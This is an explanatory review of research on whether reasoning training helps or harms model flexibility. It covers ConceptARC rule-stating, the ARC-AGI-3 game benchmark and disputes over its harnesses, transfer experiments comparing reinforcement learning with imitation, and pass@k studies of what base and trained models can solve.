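A model can produce a correct grid without finding the rule the designer had in mind. In October 2025, Beger and colleagues tested for this by asking three reasoning models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy grid tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". When the models received the grids as text and had no tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 60.2%, compared with 73% for people.

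One researcher then classified each stated rule, and another reviewed the classification. For the task with the top and bottom objects, Claude gave the intended rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and deleting the first two. This rule fits the examples, but it relies on digits that are arbitrary labels, and it produced a wrong grid for the test item. On a task whose intended rule was to return the middle colour, Claude picked the second-smallest of the least frequent digits and happened to get the right answer.

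With Python tools available, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure for people was about 7%, but Beger and colleagues could not classify another 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If the unclassified rules were like the rest, the human figure would be about 9%. On the extreme assumption that all of them were unintended or wrong, it would be 26%, and the gap would almost disappear.

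A more serious problem is that people saw pictures and the models saw digits, so only the models could use shortcuts based on the digits. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested people on the text version. They reply, fairly, that earlier claims about humanlike abstraction in these models were based on this same text version.

Shortcuts like these make models less flexible because a rule about digits fails when somebody renumbers the colours. The researchers' preliminary experiments suggest that models have overfitted to the standard numbering on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as well. Three non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o, scored much lower, but the researchers didn't classify their rules, so the study can't show whether reasoning training encourages shortcuts.

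Scores can also understate how well a model understands the tasks, because it may find the rule but fail to produce the right grid. Given images and Python tools, o3 produced the right grid for only 29.2% of tasks but stated the intended rule for 40.0%.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nothing moves until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what counts as winning.

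In a game code-named cd82, the screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a target picture. One key rotates the container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that the aim is to recreate the picture, and that which side gets painted depends on the way the container is facing.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If a model takes $a$ actions to complete a level and a typical successful person takes $h$, the level earns

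$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many actions as the person therefore earns 25%. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in the paper's April revision, the best launch result on the 55 hidden games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. If each game has five levels, a model would get that score by matching the human baseline on the first level of about four games and completing no other levels.

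The foundation also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would not necessarily finish them all, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the easier public games.

### How the models of spring 2026 failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May 2026, examines 160 runs. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. Staff wrote out a winning strategy for each game, used coding assistants to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

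Most often, a model identified what an action did but never built a working theory of the game from it. In cd82, Opus had identified by step 4 that one key rotated the container and by step 6 that another poured the paint. It never connected these two facts, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its actions testing that idea. Success could also mislead the models. In ka59, Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

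Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, which looks a lot like the Einstellung effect. GPT-5.5 had closer to the opposite problem, which "inflexible" describes poorly. In ar25 it correctly identified a mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi without committing to any theory.

The analysis gives no counts for each kind of error and includes no non-reasoning models, so it can't show that reasoning training makes these errors more common. In addition, GPT-5.5's reasoning came from separate runs in a special mode, because the normal test didn't return it.

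### What the harness let the models remember

The test software may have caused part of the trouble. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, reports that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 screens at most.

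OpenAI changed the setup for its model GPT-5.6 Sol so that the software kept the reasoning between actions and summarised old material instead of deleting it (compaction). The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

This casts some doubt on the May analysis. If a model loses its reasoning after every move, we would expect it to keep reconsidering which game it is playing, as GPT-5.5 did. But OpenAI didn't publish a rerun of GPT-5.5 with the new settings, so it's unclear how much of its failure was due to lost reasoning.

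ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard approach, with no provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether the official setup had treated the companies' interfaces alike. Since September, ARC Prize has published scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve its hidden reasoning and compact long conversations.

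### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The Standard score is the like-for-like figure, because it holds the interface constant across companies and the scores from earlier in the year came from the same kind of setup. On that basis the record rose as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the hidden games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
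| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Astra also scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. Many news reports compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different tests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and notes that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

Even the Standard series didn't use the same prompt throughout. When Opus 4.8 held the record, at 1.5%, the foundation reworded the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward (ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). The March and May scores predate that change. The new wording could have helped later models a little, but it is unlikely to account for a rise of this size, because the foundation had already told models in the original prompt that their whole reply would carry over.

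The May analysis describes models from that spring, and the failures it found were not a fixed limit of reasoning models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no earlier model had solved and wrote out reflection rules as equations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that Astra kept notes on objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand. Nobody has published a repeat of the 160-run analysis on these models, so it is unknown whether they still make the same errors in the games they lose.

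The best evidence that Astra learns the games is that, on the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A system that found solutions by trial and error couldn't do that. However, thinking between moves doesn't count as an action, and the run cost about $315 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt.

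ARC Prize has since listed higher scores: 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2 in November. The table doesn't list the harness used, but it lists GPT-6, Astra's generation, at 99.95%. That matches the Provider Adapter result, so the newer scores may not be comparable with 62.7%.

### What the rise can be credited to

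Astra's results at different effort settings are the nearest thing to a test of reasoning with everything else held constant:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, switching reasoning off lowered Astra's score by about three points at most. On the Standard harness, Astra generally scored higher with more reasoning effort, but it scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its working in the visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. At low effort, some of that working would move into the private reasoning and be lost. If so, the Standard harness holds back reasoning models in particular, and their scores on it underestimate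 what they can learn.

The weights are the same in every row, as in any comparison of thinking on and off, so these results don't show what reasoning training contributed.

Reasoning training is also clearly not enough by itself for a model to do well on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests. Both are almost certainly reasoning models, because models without extended reasoning were still doing badly on ARC-AGI-1 as late as March. Their ARC-AGI-3 scores may be low because they are too small, because they were trained on grids but not on games, or because of the harness.

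Practice could also have helped the leaders. The foundation deliberately makes the hidden games different from the public ones, which limits how much a developer gains by training on the public set. But a company could still generate thousands of other games in the same format and train on those, and developers had more than five months to do so between the launch and Astra.

Earlier experiments with hand-built harnesses suggest that narrow preparation transfers poorly. A harness that researchers designed around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Training on a wide variety of games might transfer much better.

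Astra and Opus 5 also differ from their predecessors in size, data and other training, in ways their developers haven't disclosed. The published ARC-AGI-3 results described here don't include any reasoning model alongside the model it was built from.

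## Training experiments on transfer between subjects

Outsiders can't tell which of a developer's many changes affected a released model's score. Researchers can avoid this problem by doing the training themselves. They train a copy of an open model on one subject, such as maths, and give the original and the copy the same tests. Both have the same size, pretraining and earlier fine-tuning, so any difference in their scores comes from the new training or from chance. Researchers can also train another copy on the same problems by a different method to find out whether the method matters.

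Researchers choose the training problems in these experiments, so it is clear which subjects count as unfamiliar. The drawback is that the experiments described here were small, with models of 0.1 to 32 billion parameters and mostly short training runs.

### Eighteen released models and their starting points

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first studied released models, then ran their own training to check their findings. They compared 18 open models, whose developers had used reinforcement learning and disclosed the training data, with the models they were built from. They used 16 benchmarks in maths, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law and finance.

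On subjects that its training had covered, the average model gained 2.87 percentage points. On other subjects, it lost 3.19 points.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Outside their training subjects, their results ranged from a loss of 27.9 points to a gain of 24.3. Twelve of the 18 lost accuracy there, and the median loss was about 2.5 points. Eight got worse even at the subjects they had trained on. The 7-billion-parameter version of Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder lost 23.3 points outside its training subject, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 24.3. Because two sizes of the same system gave opposite results, the average over 18 models is weak support for a general rule.

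Models trained on maths, code or both gained 11.08 points on maths and 5.82 on code. They lost 0.27 points on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks, which include law and medicine, so the training did not help there, but the loss is too small to call forgetting.

The five models trained only on code improved by 15.44 points on maths, more than the 9.49 they gained on code. Three of them seem to have started from plain base models, so part of their gain may come from learning to answer questions at all, the confound that Chan and colleagues described.

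Some of the losses may be due to how answers were marked. Fino1-8B, a finance model, fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe. Guessing would get about a third of these right, so a starting score of 3% suggests that the marking program rejected most answers because of their form. The further fall is therefore weak evidence about medical reasoning.

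A more basic limitation is that many of the starting points were already reasoning models. Seven of the 18 came from the small models that DeepSeek made by distilling R1, and another came from Qwen3-14B, which can also think before answering. For these eight, the comparison measures the effect of further reasoning training on a model that has already had some.

### One small model, three subjects

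Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train three copies of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one on maths, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive questions. Each run used 40,000 problems and the same settings.

The maths copy gained 3.13 points on maths and lost 1.81 on everything else combined. It got better at programming, but its losses on the knowledge questions outweighed that gain. The code copy improved at code and got significantly worse outside it, including on the knowledge questions.

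Unexpectedly, the third copy got significantly worse at knowledge-intensive questions, the subject it had practised, and significantly better at maths. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning contains the components of structured reasoning, so practising it helps with both. Their suggestion doesn't explain why the copy got worse at knowledge-intensive questions. Perhaps questions about law and medicine depend mainly on facts, which a model this small often lacks and a reward can't supply. Any practice at working towards a checkable answer may still help with maths.

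They then repeated the maths run with a different algorithm, which made little difference. Starting from a different model, the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, did change the results, though they play this down. After the same kind of training, it gained 6.47 points on maths and 1.41 on the other subjects, and both gains were statistically significant.

Hu and colleagues emphasise the gap between the two gains, which at 5.06 points is almost the same as the distilled model's 4.94, and conclude that poor generalisation is inherent to this training. The gap does show that most of the benefit stays close to the training subject. But whether the model gained or lost on the other subjects matters more for judging whether it is less flexible than its predecessor. The model gained on those subjects in the one run that started from a model without reasoning training.

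This result suggests that some of the losses in this study come from retraining models that imitation had already specialised. But a single run isn't enough to settle the question, especially since the Llama model also differs from the distilled one in size and pretraining.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same maths problems

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 released reasoning models. They found that maths gains transferred to other tasks much better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation. The released models also differed in many other ways, so the researchers then compared the two methods directly by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 maths problems.

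Two copies learned by imitation from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One imitated solutions written with thinking on, and the other imitated solutions written with thinking off. In both cases the researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer. A third copy learned by GRPO and was rewarded for correct answers. These are the average scores on three groups of four benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
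|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, thinking on | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, thinking off | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

"Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medical exam questions, and the non-reasoning group includes conversation, following instructions and spotting invented claims. The paper reports an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on "other reasoning", but the method's four scores in that group average 51.0.

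Imitation improved maths but, in the worse case, more than halved the average score on non-reasoning tasks. Researchers call this loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning on the same problems improved maths more and caused no forgetting, so the imitation copies' loss of general ability was not a necessary trade-off for better maths.

It is less clear what the imitation copies lost. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a text contains an invented claim, so guessing should be right about half the time. The base model scored 35.7% and the imitation copies 2.3% and 3.3%. The copies probably scored so low because they stopped giving answers the marking program could recognise. In an example from Huan and colleagues, the copy trained on thinking filled its response to a request for a resignation email with "Wait" and "Alternatively". It may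 have learned to deliberate about everything, and some of its old knowledge may be intact.

This would still be a real loss to anyone using the model, and marking can't account for all of it. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, both imitation copies fell from 69.2% to about 42%, while the reinforcement learning copy scored 70.0%. In Fu and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, imitation also damaged instruction-following more than reinforcement learning did, though both did some damage.

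The base model's score also looks too low on some benchmarks. It got 10.7% on the planning benchmark, while all three trained copies got between 65% and 70%. A jump that large after maths training, whatever the method, looks more like learning to answer in the required form than learning to plan. Much of the gain in "other reasoning" may come from this one benchmark.

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that compares the relative gain in one group with the relative gain in maths:

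$$\text{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative change on non-reasoning tasks}}{\text{average relative change on maths}}$$

The index is +29 for reinforcement learning, −41 for imitation with thinking on and −250 for imitation with thinking off. The raw scores are a better guide, because the index divides by the maths gain and so becomes large when that gain is small. The thinking-off copy has the worse index of the two imitation copies because its maths gain was only 18%, but it kept more of its general ability. Its non-reasoning scores fell by an average of 45% of their original values, compared with 65% for the other imitation copy.

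Different starting models are one likely reason why reinforcement learning preserved general abilities here, while most of Hu and colleagues' models lost some. Huan and colleagues trained a base model with 14 billion parameters, whereas Hu and colleagues mostly trained a much smaller one that had already been through distillation. The tests also differ, since conversation and spotting invented claims require less specialised knowledge than law and medicine.

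### Agents trained in one environment

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an agent, a model that acts in a series of steps, such as searching an online shop and then opening a product page. They trained it in one text-based environment at a time and tested it in the others. ALFWorld is a simulated household where the agent might have to find an apple and slice it. WebShop is an online shop, Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, and SciWorld is a laboratory.

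The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so further training could hardly make its performance there worse. The researchers therefore prepared two better starting versions. They trained one briefly with reinforcement learning in WebShop, and trained the other to imitate expert demonstrations in SciWorld and the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop.

Reinforcement learning in one environment always raised the success rate there, but it lowered 16 of the 18 scores in environments where the model had not been trained. For example, when the version first trained by imitation went through reinforcement learning in ALFWorld, its success rate rose from 21.9% to 82.5% there and fell from 38.3% to 30.5% in WebShop.

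In these runs, the model wrote reasoning before each action. When it was trained and tested without written reasoning, its success rate was still 73.2% in ALFWorld but fell to 1.0% in WebShop.

The lack of reasoning during the test can't explain the collapse by itself. Models trained without reasoning in Sokoban and SciWorld still scored 25.8% and 32.5% in WebShop. The collapse was specific to training in ALFWorld without reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment, and that having to explain each step discourages this.

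Written reasoning did not always help. In four of the comparisons, three of them on Sokoban, the version without it did better in the environment not used for training. Written reasoning could also slow learning. After training in Sokoban, the imitation-prepared version reached 74.8% there without reasoning and 49.8% with it.

Still, written reasoning usually preserved flexibility here, whereas it often reduced flexibility on Jang and colleagues' altered riddles. The length of the reasoning may explain part of the difference. In ALFWorld the model could write at most 512 tokens per step, while R1 might use thousands on a riddle, which gives it much more opportunity to abandon a correct reading.

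### Broader practice

The agent study also qualifies the finding that imitation causes forgetting. The imitation-prepared version had seen examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld but none from Sokoban. When Liu and colleagues later trained it in Sokoban, its WebShop score fell by only 4.3 points, while the version without imitation lost 19.4 points. But when they trained it in WebShop, its Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other version's score barely changed.

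Imitation thus protected the abilities that the examples covered and left others more likely to decline. Huan and colleagues trained their imitation copies only on maths, so by the same principle we would expect those copies to get much worse at everything else.

Adding irrelevant details to the training tasks can also help a model generalise more broadly. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added such details, like the colour of a wall, to about half of the training episodes. Combined success in the untrained environments rose in all six runs, although some individual scores fell. The imitation-prepared version scored 21.9% in ALFWorld before training in WebShop. It scored 17.0% after training without the distractions and 25.8% after training with them.

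These experiments don't show whether this kind of practice would also help with the script concordance tests, where reasoning models gave too much weight to irrelevant facts.

However, adding more kinds of training task is not always what improves results. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) reports a case where the added tasks improved results even though they were less like the final test than the original training tasks.

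Pang and Wang gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function and its output, and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. Suppose the function replaces each digit of a string with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 31. The first digit must have been 3 or 8 and the second 1 or 6, so 31, 36, 81 and 86 are all correct inputs. A model can work out an input digit by digit, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or guess whole strings and check them, which they call enumeration.

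After reinforcement learning on 18 such functions, the model was right about 90% of the time on six new functions with outputs of the same length, and it used derivation in 85% of its responses. The researchers then tried harder tasks. Accuracy stayed above 80% when they asked for three to six inputs, but fell to 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length. On the three harder versions of the test, the model used derivation less than half the time, and most of its failures were lists of guesses that continued until the token limit.

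A second model was trained on an equal mix of these tasks and tasks with only one correct input. It did no better on the familiar kind of problem, but on the harder ones it used derivation almost twice as often and was much more accurate.

Pang and Wang explain this by how much each step of a method narrows down the answer. They measure the information needed to find a correct input in bits:

$$D = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{number of possible inputs}}{\text{number of correct inputs}}\right)$$

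With the remainder function and six digits, 64 of the million possible inputs are correct, so $D$ is about 13.9 bits. Deriving one digit gives 2.3 of those bits, and deriving all six gives the full amount. A wrong guess at the whole string rules out only one of the million inputs. Going from six digits to ten adds four steps to the derivation, but it lowers the chance that a random guess is right from 1 in 15,625 to about 1 in 10 million. Guessing can therefore succeed on short problems and fail badly on longer ones. Guessing earns less reward during training on tasks with a single correct answer, which favours derivation.

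Their theory correctly predicted that a shorter token limit and extra conditions on the digits would also increase derivation. The model used derivation most often when three quarters of the training tasks had a single answer, but it was less accurate than with the equal mix because it made more mistakes in carrying out the method.

The main comparison is between two trained models, so it shows that the choice of training tasks matters, but not that reinforcement learning made the model worse than it was before. The harder tests also all use strings of digits, so they test transfer to harder problems rather than to other subjects.

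Pang and Wang tested both trained models, neither of which they had trained on maths, on six maths benchmarks. The average score rose from 35.1% for the original model to 35.9% for the first trained model and 39.8% for the one with mixed practice. This is encouraging, but nearly nine tenths of the larger gain comes from three short competitions, where the model with mixed practice solved nine more problems in total than the original.

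### Skills the base model already has

In all of these experiments, the starting model had been trained on a large part of the internet, so nobody knows exactly what it had already learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by pretraining their own small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems. They controlled how many operations each problem needed and what it was about, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

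One experiment tested whether reinforcement learning can transfer a skill to a new setting. In pretraining, the models saw problems with up to 20 operations in one setting but only the simplest, two-operation problems in another. The researchers varied how common these simple problems were. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at all levels of difficulty.

Half of the reinforcement learning problems came from the second setting. Even so, the models failed to learn the skill there when that setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve even the hardest problems there. This difference makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already produces occasionally.

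The difficulty of the practice problems had a similar effect. A model pretrained on problems of two to ten operations learned to solve longer ones when it practised on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which were slightly beyond what it could do reliably. Practice on problems it could already solve made it more reliable but did not extend the range of problems it could solve within 128 attempts. When the practice problems were far too hard, it succeeded too rarely to learn from them.

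Zhang and colleagues also split a fixed amount of computing between reinforcement learning and an earlier stage of training on worked problems of the same difficulty. On the hardest problems, a combination of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer added another 4 to 5% on problems of 15 to 20 operations.

The 1% threshold almost certainly doesn't apply to large models, which may need far less exposure or have other skills to draw on. The general point is more likely to hold, and it would also help explain why maths training improved code but did little for law in Hu and colleagues' study. General-purpose models have usually seen a lot of code in pretraining, and programming and maths share many basic steps.

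### Variety and length

Written reasoning can reduce generalisation even when a model has learned from perfect examples. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained models to say whether statements in formal logic are true or false, using a new dataset of more than 23 million statements, each with a computer-checked proof. For each type of statement, they trained one copy of a model to write the proof and then the verdict, and another to give only the verdict. Both copies were trained on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median and tested on statements with longer proofs.

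The title refers to the shapes of the tasks. Some types of statement are like a boule, a round loaf, because they include many different statements, most with fairly short proofs. Other types are like a baguette, with little variety and sometimes very long proofs. One baguette-like type is based on the pigeonhole principle, the rule that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole.

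The models that wrote proofs usually did better on the varied types, especially the larger ones, while the models that answered directly did better on the narrow types. The gap reached 50 percentage points on the pigeonhole statements for a model with 7 billion parameters. Tong and colleagues found the same pattern in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama model families.

The models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong verdicts. They failed on the long proofs mainly because they often never finished, and so gave no verdict. The 50-point gap therefore seems to reflect trouble managing a long text more than bad logic. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary of the work for a wider audience, says that long reasoning dilutes the information a model needs to reach the right answer.

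The models that answered directly may also have had an advantage they wouldn't have on other tests. The pigeonhole statements vary so little that a rule of thumb for short ones may keep working on long ones, and a correct verdict counts however the model reached it.

Both copies started from the same model, so the comparison is well matched, but it is between two kinds of new training and doesn't show that either copy lost an old ability. The models learned by imitating proofs from a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends, whereas a model that learns by reinforcement could find shorter routes to a proof. Tong and colleagues caution that their set-up is not a complete model of such systems.

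### When training on one subject harms another

Training models to imitate examples from a single subject produced the clearest losses. Huan and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence because it compared both training methods using the same base model and the same problems. Its result is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' two matched pairs, in which imitation made models less willing to leave a question unanswered. But the agent experiments suggest that the narrow range of examples causes much of the loss.

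Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but it can still cause some. Maths training left general abilities intact in a 14-billion-parameter model, while training in ALFWorld, a simulated household, made an 8-billion-parameter agent worse at shopping. The variety of the training tasks could explain the difference. Tens of thousands of maths problems require many different methods, whereas an agent in ALFWorld repeats a small set of actions in the same format. This remains a guess, because no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of training on the same model.

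Whether reinforcement learning improves a model in another subject seems to depend mostly on what that subject has in common with the training problems and on what the model already knew. Maths practice can help a model that has some grasp of programming. But a model can't learn a legal rule from being told that its answer to a geometry problem was right, so for subjects like law the realistic hope is that maths training does no harm.

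These conditions also make the overall comparison with predecessors less negative than Hu and colleagues' average suggests. Average scores rose both in maths and outside it in the two reinforcement learning runs on maths that started from models without reasoning training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B-Base. The losses came mainly from imitation, retraining specialised models and practice in a single environment.

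### From small open models to frontier ones

Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are trained for much longer and on many more subjects than the models in these experiments. Each of Hu and colleagues' main runs updated a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 625 times. R1-Zero, already an old model, has hundreds of times as many parameters and was updated 10,400 times. Longer training could make forgetting worse, and the gap between trained and untrained subjects widened during Hu and colleagues' maths run before levelling off.

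The evidence on model size is mixed, even though a larger model has more room to learn something new without overwriting what it knows. Among the released models, Hu and colleagues found that gains in the trained subjects grew faster with size than gains in other subjects, so larger models had a wider gap between the two but did not necessarily lose more in the other subjects. One model family went from a large loss to a large gain between 7 and 14 billion parameters, so any trend can't safely be extended to models many times larger.

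The biggest difference between these experiments and commercial training is the variety of the data. Most of the experiments trained models on one subject to measure transfer to others. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant has strong reasons to mix in other material and to repair any damage it notices before release. The experiments therefore overstate the losses that users of a frontier model would see in common subjects such as law or medicine.

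These experiments may be a better guide to subjects that developers neither train on nor test. Rewarding correct maths answers does nothing to protect abilities that the maths problems don't use, whatever the model's size. How much such abilities decline in frontier models is unknown, because outsiders can rarely test a model immediately before and after its reasoning training.

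## Repeated sampling: can reasoning training solve what the base model cannot?

Most of the scores so far come from one attempt per problem, or from an average over several attempts. Repeated sampling tests whether a model can ever solve a problem. In April 2025, researchers in China reported that base models given enough attempts solved more problems than the reasoning models built from them. This is the best-known evidence that reasoning training narrows what a model can do, and much of the dispute about it is over how much rare successes should count.

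### How pass@k works

To estimate pass@k, the average chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, researchers draw more than k answers per problem, since exactly k would give a noisy result. If c of the n answers to a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k answers that contain no correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 is 0.5. When k equals n, there is only one possible set, so the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1. This makes the right-hand end of a pass@k curve less reliable than the rest.

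Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves them with chances of 0.30 and 0.02 per attempt, and a trained model with chances of 0.90 and 0. Then

$$\text{base: } 1 - \frac{0.70^k + 0.98^k}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{trained: } \frac{1 - 0.10^k}{2}$$

On a single attempt, the trained model scores 0.45 and the base model 0.16. The base model overtakes the trained model at k = 7. At k = 256, the base model reaches about 0.997, while the trained model stays at 0.50 because it never solves the second problem.

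If the trained model's chance of solving that problem on each attempt were 0.001 instead of 0, its pass@256 would be about 0.61 and its pass@4,096 would be 0.99. A gap at k = 256 therefore can't distinguish a lost ability from one that has become very rare.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and questions about images. For maths they used Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with versions of these models that other researchers had trained with GRPO on two standard sets of maths problems. They also tested two stronger RLVR models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B.

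The trained models did better at small k. The base models caught up when k was in the tens or hundreds, then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the 2024 AIME competition but lost the lead. The curves for programming and image tasks had the same shape.

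The base models ended up ahead even though Yue and colleagues gave them no solved examples in the prompt and many of the models' answers were unformatted or nonsensical.

The trained models solved almost no problems that their predecessors didn't. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its predecessor had missed, but failed on four that its predecessor had solved.

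Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it as training went on. These are the results in per cent:

| GRPO updates | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
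| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 updates, pass@1 on new problems rose by 15 points and pass@256 fell by less than one. In the next 300, pass@1 on new problems rose by only 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4, while the model gained 16 points on its training problems. Most of the drop in pass@256 therefore came while the model was overfitting to a small training set, so training on many more problems might reduce it.

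Yue and colleagues write in their summary that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large k, which is too strong. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%).

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by The Decoder, called the results unsurprising. He pointed out that reinforcement learning for the main maths models used only two data sets, which are good for controlled experiments but "not great for showing the fundamental limits of RL training". Yue replied that the study was about models trained by reinforcement learning alone, and that OpenAI's models presumably also had fine-tuning and distillation.

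### Imitation on the same problems

Distillation had a different effect. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned by imitating R1, beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation can teach a model new methods, while RLVR makes it use existing ones more often. But R1 is far larger than the distilled model, which was also trained on different problems from the RLVR models.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of maths problems, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitation. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning version scored higher on a single attempt (40.8%, against 36.0% for the imitation version). With 256 attempts, the imitation version scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement learning version 55.2%. Across six benchmarks, imitation never reduced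 the number of problems solved within 256 attempts compared with the base model. Reinforcement learning reduced it on four and raised it slightly on the other two, which have only 30 problems each.

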